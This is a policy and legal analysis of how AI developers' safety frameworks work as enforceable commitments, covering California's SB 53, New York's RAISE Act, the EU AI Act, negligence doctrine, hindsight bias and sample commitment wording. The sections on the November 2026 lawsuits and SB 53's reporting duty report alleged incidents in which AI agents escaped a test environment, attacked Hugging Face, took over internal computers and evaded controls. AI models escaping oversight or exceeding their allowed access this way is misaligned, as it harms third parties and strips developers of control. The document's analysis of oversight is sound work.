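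General language helped the plaintiff much less in *Valdez v. United States* (1995). A visitor fell at a waterfall in Kings Canyon National Park and argued that the National Park Service should have done more to protect or warn him. The agency's policies gave priority to saving human life, but a federal appeals court rejected his claim, holding that the policies set broad goals and let employees choose how to pursue them.

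In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine that had infected their child. The family alleged that federal officials had a policy of testing every batch and blocking any that failed, but had released a bad batch anyway. The Court reasoned that if this was true, the officials had no discretion to exercise.

*Valdez* and *Berkovitz* applied a rule that protects the federal government from suits over its policy choices. A private developer can't use that defence, but the cases are still useful to a litigant because the rule requires courts to separate specific instructions from general aims. A promise to test after every fourfold increase in compute resembles the alleged batch-testing policy in *Berkovitz*, while a promise of "appropriate safeguards" is closer to the Park Service's concern for human life in *Valdez*.

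A company's policy may also fail to help a plaintiff because it promises nothing. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2009), workers at foreign factories sued Wal-Mart over their working conditions, relying on the code of conduct in its supply contracts. A federal appeals court found that Wal-Mart had reserved the right to inspect the factories without promising to do so, and rejected the workers' claims, including one for negligence. A developer whose framework states that it "may" pause development could similarly argue that it never promised to pause.

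### Judging precautions after the harm

Scott and Triantis treat a court's later knowledge as an advantage in choosing proxies, but it also exposes the choice to hindsight bias.

*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested how hindsight affects judgments of negligence, using the case of a city deciding whether to pay for flood precautions. Some participants considered the question in advance, as if at an administrative hearing. Others read parallel evidence as jurors in a lawsuit after a flood had damaged a property. Of those judging in advance, 24% thought the precaution was justified, while 57% of those judging afterwards found the city negligent for not taking it. Giving a further group of participants instructions designed to counteract hindsight made no significant difference.

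The experiment gave participants something close to a numerical rule, since the precaution was worthwhile if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10%. The city was still exposed to hindsight bias because participants had to estimate that chance, and those who knew about the flood gave higher estimates. Korobkin expects hindsight to make standards stricter but not rules, but the experiment suggests an exception for rules that require someone to estimate a risk. Hindsight should have fairly little effect on a clause that depends on whether a test took place, but it may affect one that depends on whether the risk exceeded 1 in 1,000, unless the developer recorded a credible estimate before the release.

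Later experiments found the same effect in other settings. In *Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias* (1996), LaBine and LaBine asked 297 people about a therapist whose patient had made threats. About a quarter of those who read that the patient had become violent found the therapist negligent, compared with fewer than a tenth of those who read that he hadn't or read nothing about the outcome. In *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases* (1999), Hastie, Schkade and Payne asked about a dangerous stretch of railway. Roughly a third of participants judging beforehand would have made the railroad stop its trains, while about two thirds of those judging after an accident found it liable for punitive damages. This comparison is inexact because punitive damages require more than ordinary carelessness.

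In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (2023), Kneer and Skoczeń ran ten experiments with 2,043 participants. People who read about a harmful outcome thought the harm had been more probable, and attributed more negligence as a result. The researchers tried three ways to reduce the effect, with mixed success.

Judges can sometimes resist hindsight bias. In *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (2011), Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich gave more than 900 American judges cases about police searches. The judges ruled similarly whether they were deciding before the search or already knew that the police had found evidence. The law on searches has many detailed precedents, which may have kept the judges from relying on intuition. A jury interpreting "appropriate safeguards" would have no such guidance. But the study didn't compare detailed law with vague law, so it is only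 a reasonable guess that the precedents helped.

Hindsight would change the values in the $50 million example. Suppose it raises the plaintiff's chance of winning from 40% to 60% under the open clause, and from 10% to 20% where a careless developer complied with a precise clause, while the chance stays at 80% where the developer broke it. The claims are then worth $24 million, $8 million and $38 million respectively. Precise clauses would help plaintiffs on average only if careless conduct broke them more than 53% of the time, up from 31%. A developer that expects harsh juries therefore has more reason to write precise clauses, provided it complies with them.

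### The November 2026 lawsuits

Two lawsuits filed in San Francisco Superior Court in November 2026 challenge developers' safety practices under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither includes a negligence claim. According to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*, the suit Florida filed in June includes two counts of negligence but is mainly about how ChatGPT affects users.

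CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business on November 12. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites the Unfair Competition Law as its only legal basis.

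Dino (2026) explains in *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* that the groups allege the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property, including computers. They want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying any more models. The groups also allege that AI threats forced them to divert resources from other work. They need an allegation like this because private plaintiffs can sue under the statute only if they have lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the Supreme Court of California held that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter an unlawful practice.

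In their opening argument, the nonprofits rely on incidents and the companies' admissions about the danger rather than on the wording of any safety framework. One such admission is the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance that AI goes very badly. The nonprofits allege that the defendants have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm and no reliable way to control their models. If that is true, no safeguards now available would be appropriate, and more precise commitments wouldn't help the companies. In a negligence case, the same admissions would mainly help show that the harm was foreseeable.

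Four days later, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

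California comes closer to relying on OpenAI's commitments. Its Attorney General alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it had "appropriate safeguards", and that these assurances were misleading. In the filing's opening paragraphs, the Attorney General doesn't quote a threshold from the Preparedness Framework or identify the internal policies that OpenAI allegedly broke, but does say that OpenAI claimed its safeguards included robust monitoring and secure test environments.

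In Scott and Triantis's terms, OpenAI had already supplied the proxies. The state can compare OpenAI's description with what happened, so it doesn't need to begin with an expert's theory of what was appropriate. OpenAI's agents got out of the test environment, and OpenAI claims it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. This approach also avoids the argument over whether the models had reached the Critical threshold.

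The remedies also differ from those in a negligence case. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state wants monetary damages, but the complaint's title lists an injunction, abatement of the nuisance, civil penalties and other equitable relief. According to Xinhua, the state also wants restitution and the surrender of profits, and the penalties would be $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

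The total penalty depends on what counts as one violation. If each of 80 incidents counts once against each of the two OpenAI entities, the penalties come to $400,000. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about deceptive encyclopedia sales, the Supreme Court of California counted violations by the number of victims. By that count, misleading a million people could bring billions of dollars in penalties. The amount per violation is a rule, but a court will decide afterwards how many violations there were.

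Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Pointing to other labs would be a weak defence to negligence, because a whole industry can be careless, but it might help OpenAI argue that the attack was harder to prevent than the state claims. The later improvements don't answer the allegation that earlier assurances were misleading.

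Formal responses in both cases were not yet due in early December 2026, because defendants in California generally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint.

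## Working out what changes when a law makes developers follow their own frameworks

Before 2026, a developer that broke its own safety framework risked bad publicity and having the breach used as evidence in a lawsuit, but usually not a fine. California changed this with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026. A large developer must now write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and the state can fine it for violating that framework. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Governor Gavin Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states when he signed it. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

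The legislature required developers to follow their own frameworks but let them decide most of the content. This gives developers a new reason to write vaguely, because the state can now punish them for breaking a promise, and a breach is much easier to prove when the promise is precise.

### What SB 53 fixes and leaves open

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), mixes rules and standards.

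| Part of the law | Rules | Standards |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; for the framework duties, revenue above $500 million | None |
| "Catastrophic risk" | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | A "foreseeable and material" risk; a model that would "materially contribute" |
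| Framework | Publish it; cover ten topics | How the developer "approaches" each topic |
| Changes | Review every year; publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days | Update "as appropriate"; what counts as "material" |
| Public statements | None | No "materially false or misleading" statements, unless made in good faith and reasonable |
| Penalty | At most $1 million per violation; only the Attorney General can sue for it | An amount that depends on "severity" |

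The law sets how large a disaster has to be but not how likely, so courts might disagree about whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of 60 deaths is "material" or remote.

The ten topics include the thresholds a developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks of using models internally. But a developer only has to describe its approach to each. On outside assessors, for example, OpenAI writes in its legal framework that it "may solicit" input from external experts, which doesn't commit it to asking anyone.

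Even under a vague framework, a developer has to make some statements that can be checked. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments required by its framework, their results and how far outsiders were involved. If it claims to have run a test it didn't run, it may break the ban on false statements, however loosely its framework is worded.

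The good-faith exception covers only these statements. If a developer's staff honestly misread a confusing clause and then announce that they complied with it, the law may excuse the announcement, but it has no such exception for the failure to comply. This could matter in disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous".

By January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of the models and companies it covers. The department has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple that decision is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria are close to the qualities that Kaplow and Diver looked for in a rule. The law doesn't require developers to consider any of them when writing their frameworks.

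### The price of a precise promise

A short calculation shows how the law rewards vagueness. Apart from the statutory maximum, the figures are invented. Suppose a developer promises to finish a certain test within 30 days of training a model, and has a 10% chance of missing the deadline. If it does, the Attorney General has a 60% chance of finding out and proving it. At the maximum penalty, the promise costs the developer:

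0.10 × 0.60 × $1,000,000 = $60,000 per model

If the developer promises to test "as appropriate" instead, it may be just as likely to fall short, but the state might have only a 5% chance of proving it. The expected penalty is $5,000, compared with zero if the developer makes no promise. For five models a year, the expected penalties total $6 million with 20 specific promises, $500,000 with 20 vague ones and zero with none.

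These totals are upper limits, because the penalty depends on severity and a slightly late test would hardly deserve $1 million. Even $6 million is just over 1% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the framework duties, so the fine alone is a fairly weak reason for a large company to avoid precise wording.

An expected penalty of $0.6 million is an even weaker reason to keep an expensive promise. If keeping the promise would delay a release at a cost of $50 million, the developer saves money by breaking it. Gallagher makes a similar point by comparing the $1 million maximum penalty with OpenAI's valuation at the time, $730 billion.

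The exposure could be much larger for promises about routine work, because the law doesn't define what counts as one violation. A developer might promise to monitor every internal task its models perform and then miss 10,000 of them. The maximum penalty would be $10 billion if a court counted each missed task separately, but $1 million if it counted them all as one violation. A cautious lawyer would probably advise against the word "every", although constant monitoring may be one of the most useful things a developer could promise.

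SB 53 also gives developers reasons to be careful. It protects safety staff who report violations, which makes a breach more likely to be discovered. If the state finds that a company broke its own safety rules, the lost customers could cost the company far more than the fine.

### What an injured person gains

The hospital patient's family can't collect the penalty, but they might argue negligence per se, on the grounds that SB 53 required the developer to comply with its framework, so breaking the framework violated a safety statute. In California, if that argument succeeds, the developer is presumed negligent. The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done.

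The family's main difficulty is that negligence per se covers only the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent, and SB 53 is about much larger disasters. The family could reply that the same safeguards prevent both small and large attacks, though this argument would be more convincing if the attack had hit 200 hospitals.

A court might also object to letting a private company write the content of a safety statute, since Ohio's Supreme Court wouldn't extend negligence per se even to a state building code. It could share the Indiana court's worry in *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* that companies held to their own rules would write modest ones. SB 53's opening findings also suggest that the legislature didn't equate frameworks with reasonable care. They describe the law's aim as transparency and add that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

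If negligence per se fails, the family can still use the broken promise as evidence of carelessness, because SB 53 doesn't limit remedies under existing law.

Another route is the ban on "unlawful" practices in California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs rely on violations of other statutes. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the Supreme Court of California allowed a claim based on a federal statute even though Congress had removed the right to sue under it directly. A developer would point out that only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53's penalties. But a plaintiff who had lost money or property could reply that this restriction covers penalties, not court orders.

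The Attorney General may also have practical reasons to prefer the Unfair Competition Law. The state is seeking restitution, profits and court orders over the Hugging Face attack, and SB 53's penalty section doesn't provide for them. However, the Unfair Competition Law's penalties are smaller. At the $2,500 per violation that Xinhua reports, it would take 400 violations to match one maximum penalty under SB 53.

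### Two documents for each company

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that on December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish its plans for complying with SB 53. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, sabotage by AI, and loss of control.

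Anthropic said the older policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company thinks best practice should be, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from" legal requirements. This is reasonable, since a company that wants to experiment with stricter safeguards may not want to risk a fine whenever an experiment fails. But Gallagher, in an article published through the Midas Project, says the compliance document defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. If so, the law doesn't enforce the more useful promises.

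Anthropic also said the law would ensure that companies couldn't abandon their commitments "quietly". Two months later, it openly removed the promise to pause from its voluntary policy. SB 53 wouldn't have prevented this even if the policy had been Anthropic's legal framework, because a developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification on time. Having two documents therefore matters more when a company breaks a promise than when it repeals one. The justification is still valuable. Stelling and colleagues point out that without change logs and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is adapting its commitments or weakening them.

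OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework, which serves as its framework under both California law and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and that the new document applied relevant parts of it to specific legal duties. The two documents compare as follows:

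| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage |
| Highest cyber threshold | "Critical" | "Tier 3", in nearly the same words |
| Response | Halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Don't deploy a model with unacceptable risk unless added safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it |

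The legal document is stronger in some respects. It applies to much smaller disasters, and it adds harmful manipulation and loss of control as risk categories. In it, OpenAI also promises to assess the framework every 12 months. But OpenAI copied the cyber threshold without the firm promise that went with it. Under the legal document, development can continue if risk is "within acceptable levels", and OpenAI decides what is acceptable.

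That omission is what you would expect from a company trying to limit its legal exposure, but it doesn't prove that motive. SB 53 doesn't ask for a promise to halt, and a compliance document may naturally stick to what the law requires. xAI dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty six months after SB 53 took effect, which also fits the incentive without proving the motive.

### The missing risk tiers for Astra

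In September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had assigned no tiers under its new framework to the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project said didn't cover loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it publishes its findings in system cards and safety frameworks.

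Tyler Johnston, the watchdog's founder, described the law's requirement: "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it." The difficulty is deciding which rules OpenAI had set. In its framework, OpenAI says it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which allows it to leave them out in some cases. It also doesn't clearly promise to publish a tier for every model. Forlini reports that each tier comes with its own safeguards, but OpenAI only promises to tailor safeguards "as appropriate".

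Other sentences are firmer. OpenAI says it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that it reviews the tiers in each category when deciding whether to accept a risk and documents the results in a report for each model. SB 53 separately requires a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment carried out under the framework.

If OpenAI assessed Astra's loss-of-control risk under the framework, it had to publish a summary. Otherwise, it has to explain why it skipped an assessment it says it makes.

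OpenAI's best answer is that its existing reports contain the required assessments under different names. SB 53 allows a developer to publish the required information within a larger document such as a system card, and a finding that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity conveys much the same information as a Tier 3 rating. This answer works well for cyberattacks but is harder to apply to loss of control, where OpenAI would have to show that its tests of alignment and monitoring amounted to the required assessments. OpenAI also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", which may excuse an uncertain result but doesn't obviously excuse the failure to report one.

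The missing tier labels are therefore weak evidence of a violation by themselves. A missing loss-of-control assessment would be much stronger evidence, so someone investigating the allegation should ask OpenAI for that assessment, whatever its name.

### An attack that the reporting duty missed

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the 2026 attack on Hugging Face fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, even though it was an obvious candidate for reporting. OpenAI still disclosed the attack.

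The definition of an incident explains most of this. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and data theft causes neither. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only if the disaster is on the scale of 50 victims or $1 billion. Both criteria are rules, and both were underinclusive here.

A more open-ended part of the definition might have covered the attack. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", unless this happens in a test designed to produce such behaviour. That exception arguably didn't apply, because a hacking test isn't designed to make a model deceive its developer. But the state would still have had to prove both deception and an increase in catastrophic risk.

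In August 2026, OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask for changes to SB 53. It wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI wanted the law to go beyond reporting.

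The proposed definition would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face even if nobody was injured. But it requires harm to a third party, so it wouldn't cover agents taking over OpenAI's own research computers, which the Attorney General of California alleges also happened. OpenAI proposed handling internal controls separately, through stronger cybersecurity throughout development. A definition based on one accident can easily fail to cover later ones, as Holmes's rule for railway crossings did.

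### Laws that judge the safeguards directly

New York's legislature took a different approach in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. That version required "appropriate safeguards" to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm and banned the release of a model that would create such a risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The revised law requires large developers to publish frameworks and follow them. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

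The June version was vaguer but would have given developers less reason to write vague frameworks. A court would have decided whether the safeguards were appropriate regardless of what the company had promised, so careful wording couldn't have protected the company much. But developers would have had to guess what a court would accept. Under the final version, a developer can reduce that uncertainty by promising less.

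The European Union also judges the safeguards directly. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and companies can sign a code of practice to show how they comply. Signatories adopt "appropriate" safety mitigations and proceed only if the remaining risk is "acceptable". METR (2025) published a sample framework based mainly on the code, but it includes placeholders that each developer must fill in.

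The European Commission's AI Office applies these words. Unlike a jury, it can ask a company for information and challenge its reasoning before anyone is hurt. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, which is 300 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

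Because OpenAI uses one document in both places, a European decision about "acceptable" risk could also affect its conduct in California. But OpenAI has kept some commitments separate. It promises a plan to correct any failure to follow the European code, but makes no such promise about SB 53.

### Auditors as a new source of content

The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois's law, signed in July, is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

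Auditors may start work sooner under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum requirements for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before they know what to check against.

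Auditors could gradually give vague words a shared meaning. If one decides that "acceptable" risk requires a numerical estimate and explains why, the next can follow the same approach, much as lawyers learned from the FTC's privacy settlements. This depends on whether outsiders can read the reports. In a critique of an OpenAI policy blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology argues that audits of severe risks also rely on test methods and certified assessors that don't yet exist and will take years to create.

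Better auditors won't help much if the framework requires little. Gallagher expects that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its legal framework because the company designed it to be easy to satisfy.

### How much the law should prescribe

The policy analyst Dean Ball has defended SB 53's lack of detailed requirements, arguing, in Gallagher's summary, that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best practices and that technologists should lead. This is a strong argument against writing particular tests into a statute, because a test can become obsolete in a few months and a legislature may take a year to amend the law. Leaving companies free to try different methods also lets regulators learn which ones work.

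Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the technical details but objects to leaving them to the companies. She points to American accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the rules that public companies must follow and a federal regulator oversees the nonprofit. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed something similar for AI, in which the government would set the outcomes and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. No such institution exists for AI yet. It would have to write rules for dangers that nobody has measured well, without the long experience that an accounting body can draw on.

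Ball's argument is less persuasive against minimum requirements for what a framework must specify. Stelling and colleagues found that developers did poorly at defining how much risk they would tolerate, and that most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. SB 53's ten topics include neither of these, but a legislature could require both without choosing a number or a test. For example, it could make each developer state the highest yearly chance of a catastrophe it would accept and how it estimates that chance.

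Some developers would choose lenient numbers, and their estimates would be rough. But a company that wrote "5%" would have to defend that figure to customers and regulators, which it can avoid by writing "acceptable". Such a minimum would also weaken the incentive to write vaguely, because leaving out the figure would itself break the law.

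## Drafting a commitment between a rule and a standard

A developer that finds "appropriate safeguards" too vague and a fixed threshold too rigid can choose something in between. The table gives sample wording for six intermediate forms.

| Form | Sample wording | Who supplies the content, and when | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumptive rule with recorded reasons | "We will test after every fourfold increase in compute unless our safety committee publishes its reasons for not doing so." | The developer, in advance; the committee decides on exceptions as they arise | Exceptions become routine |
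| Standard with listed examples | "We will apply appropriate safeguards, such as real-time monitoring." | The developer lists examples in advance; a court or committee settles the rest later | Staff treat the list as complete, or as optional |
| Numerical floor plus a general duty | "At least 20 outside teams will attack the safeguards, and we will do any further testing the risk calls for." | The developer sets the number in advance; a court or committee settles the rest later | Staff stop at the number |
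| Safe harbour | "A model that passes the test in Appendix B has appropriate safeguards." | Whoever writes the test, in advance | A dangerous model passes |
| Standard that an outside body must fill in by a date | "By June 30, 2027, our auditor will decide what monitoring is appropriate, and we will follow its decision." | The auditor, by the deadline | The auditor is late, or too dependent on the developer |
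| Rule that expires unless renewed | "This threshold expires after 12 months unless the board reviews the evidence and renews it." | The developer, in advance and at each renewal | The board renews it without thinking, or lets it lapse |

The same number can serve as a floor or a safe harbour, with opposite effects. A developer that misses a floor has broken its promise, but one that meets it may still have to do more. A developer that meets a safe harbour has done enough, even if its safeguards were poor in some other way. Developers would need a statute to give them a safe harbour against negligence claims by strangers, because their own frameworks don't set the standard of care.

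A presumptive rule becomes more like a standard if exceptions are common, as a speed limit does when courts often excuse speeding. Publishing the reasons for each exception at least lets outsiders count the exceptions.

A commitment with a deadline or expiry date needs a default that applies once the date passes. Without one, the developer has no obligation left when a threshold lapses. A default such as "until then, we will release no model more capable than our current ones" gives the developer a reason to finish the work on time.

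### Thomas's decision tree

Kaplow's inequality compares the cost of writing a rule with the later costs of a standard. Thomas (2023), in *Rational Contract Design*, argues that people who draft contracts can't do this kind of calculation. They would first have to value what each version of a clause would achieve. For a clause that lets a company dismiss an executive for "gross misconduct", they would have to estimate how much avoiding each type of misconduct is worth and how likely the clause is to deter it. They would also need to know how long the clause will take to negotiate, which they often learn only after most of that time has passed.

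The cost of a dispute is even harder to estimate, because the drafter would have to imagine a lawsuit several years away, then guess the court, the judge, the number of experts, the odds and the date. Thomas draws on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the odds are known, as in a dice game, and uncertainty, where they aren't. He thinks future legal costs are uncertain in this sense, so trying to calculate them wastes money and produces unreliable answers.

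This is a fair criticism of any developer that would fill in Kaplow's formula with confident figures. Thomas still accepts the cost model as an ideal benchmark, and it remains useful for showing what matters, such as how many decisions a threshold will cover. For actual drafting, he proposes six questions, which the drafter answers in order until one of them settles the choice:

1. Would the vague term give you a significant strategic advantage? If so, choose it.
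2. Would the precise term reveal confidential information or send a bad signal? If so, choose the vague term.
3. Would the precise term contain serious errors or gaps, or let the other party get around it? If so, choose the vague term, but add precise examples if the remaining questions favour precision.
4. Would the precise term cost much more to draft and negotiate? If not, choose it.
5. Is the clause central to what the parties plan to do? If so, choose the precise term.
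6. Is a dispute relatively likely? If so, choose the precise term. Otherwise, choose the vague one.

Simple trees of this kind have worked well elsewhere. In one medical example that Thomas cites, three questions identified which heart patients needed a coronary care unit more accurately than doctors' intuition or a standard chart of probabilities. The evidence for his own tree is weaker. He checked its answers against lawyers' best practices for common clauses, which shows that the answers match what experienced lawyers do, but not that they save clients money.

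The first question causes trouble when a developer drafts alone, because a developer that expects to fall short of a precise promise would answer yes and write a vague one. In a contract negotiation, the other side asks the same question from its own position and pushes back, but nobody does this for a safety framework. Thomas notes that parties trying to minimise their joint costs should drop the question, because one side's strategic advantage is the other's loss. A developer that takes the public's interests seriously should drop it too.

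Without the first question, the tree gives a sensible answer for "appropriate safeguards". Confidentiality is a limited problem, since the developer can show sensitive details to an auditor privately. Attackers keep finding new methods, so a fixed list would have serious gaps. The third question therefore favours a vague term, possibly with examples. Precise wording would take more work, but safeguards are central to the commitment, so the fifth question favours precision. The result is a general duty with precise examples.

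The tree is less suited to catastrophic risks because its last question covers how likely a dispute is but not how much is at stake. A clause about who can shut down a model in an emergency might look peripheral and unlikely to cause a lawsuit, and a drafter following the tree would then leave it vague.

### Deliberate vagueness in company takeovers

Experienced negotiators sometimes keep a clause vague even when a number would be easy to write. *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (Choi and Triantis, 2010) examines agreements to buy companies, which usually let the buyer walk away if the target suffers a "material adverse change" before the sale closes. A numerical version of this clause might specify, for example, whether losing a customer who accounts for 20% of sales counts as such a change. Lawyers predicted a shift to numerical clauses after the attacks of September 2001 and again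 after the 2008 financial crisis, but few agreements changed.

Their explanation is that the cost of litigation can be useful. When a buyer backs out of the deal, the seller knows the condition of its own business better than anyone else. Suppose that suing costs $10 million and winning is worth $50 million. The seller will sue only if its chance of winning is above 20%. A seller with a healthy business might have a 70% chance and sue, while one whose business has collapsed might have a 10% chance and would not. The decision to sue is therefore evidence of what the seller knows about its business. A fixed earnings target is cheaper to apply but can give the wrong result, because a healthy company may have one bad quarter.

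The benefit of vagueness depends on how large the legal costs are relative to the amount at stake, which the parties can adjust by agreeing on a termination fee. Choi and Triantis use numerical models to show that vagueness can work better than a precise number under these conditions. They don't claim that it usually does, or compare it with other ways of solving the same problem.

The argument doesn't apply to safety frameworks, because nobody bargains over them. The family in the hospital case couldn't have asked for a better price in exchange for a vague clause, or agreed in advance on the amount at stake. In a takeover, the decision to sue is informative because the better-informed party makes it. After an AI attack, that decision falls to people like the family, who know less than the developer about how good the safeguards were, and high legal costs deter good claims along with bad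 ones. The takeover analogy works better when a large customer, such as a hospital chain, negotiates safeguards before buying access to a model.

### Rewriting one commitment in three stages

Suppose a developer's framework contains the sentence "We will apply appropriate safeguards before release." It leaves open what counts as a safeguard and whether "release" covers updates and internal use. A first revision could define the timing and add examples:

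> Before anyone except our safety testers uses a new or updated model, we will apply safeguards appropriate to the risks we have found. These will include monitoring for attempted cyberattacks and a way to suspend any user within one hour.

The words "will include" make both examples compulsory, whereas "such as" would let the developer leave them out. The developer can no longer argue that an update wasn't a release, but it can still choose its other safeguards. The patient's family can check the records to see whether the developer was monitoring the model and how quickly it could suspend the attackers. A court has a starting point for interpreting "appropriate", but it would still need experts to assess safeguards that aren't on the list, and the developer might argue that the list was meant to be enough.

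A second revision could add a numerical floor:

> At least 20 outside teams will each spend 100 hours trying to make the model help with a cyberattack. If any team succeeds, we will hold the model back until we have fixed the flaw and 20 new teams have failed. We will publish the result of every round. Even if the model passes this test, we must still apply other appropriate safeguards.

The developer now accepts a risk of delay. Even if each team has a 1% chance of success, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the 20 will succeed. Weaker safeguards can also pass by luck. If each team has a 5% chance of success, the model has about a 36% chance of passing a single round, and a developer that kept retesting without improving the safeguards would have a 74% chance of passing within three. Publishing every round makes this kind of gaming visible.

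The family gains most if the developer skipped the test or ignored a failure. As in the earlier $50 million example, the family's claim loses value if the developer passed the test but was careless in some other way. The last sentence of the draft should limit that loss. A court can use the records to check whether the tests took place, but the jury still has to decide whether the developer took reasonable care.

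A third revision could add an exception, an outside decision-maker and an expiry date:

> Our board may release a model that has failed this test only if it first publishes its reasons and our auditor's opinion. The test expires on December 31, 2027, and our auditor will set a replacement by then. If the auditor misses that date, we will release no model more capable than those already available until it sets one.

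The exception lets the developer give a model to trusted defenders, for example, even though an outside team has defeated its safeguards. The expiry date frees the developer from an outdated test, but the developer loses control over the next test and may have to wait if the auditor is late. If the board uses the exception and the hospital attack follows, the family has a dated document showing that the board knew about the weakness and went ahead. The same document helps the developer if the board's reasons were good. The court can ask a narrower question, whether those reasons justified overriding a failed test, but it already knows about the attack, so hindsight bias remains a problem.

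None of these revisions stops the developer from deleting the whole commitment. The developer could promise 90 days' notice of any change, but it could delete that promise too. Someone else has to make the commitment binding, either a customer through a contract or a government through a law.

### How specific legal requirements should be

A government that regulates safety frameworks has to decide how much of their content to specify. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test to apply separately to legislation, regulations from a government agency, and voluntary technical standards. Each of these levels usually adds detail to the one above it. The paper calls the least specific requirements "principles", such as a requirement that AI systems be "safe and secure".

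Four questions set an upper limit on how specific a requirement should be:

- How well do people understand the risk?
- Is it clear which behaviour would reduce it?
- How important is legal certainty?
- How closely do companies' incentives match the public interest?

Another four considerations help decide who should supply the detail: who has the necessary expertise and information, how often the requirement will need updating and how hard that will be, whose incentives fit the goal, and whether higher-level bodies can supervise lower-level ones.

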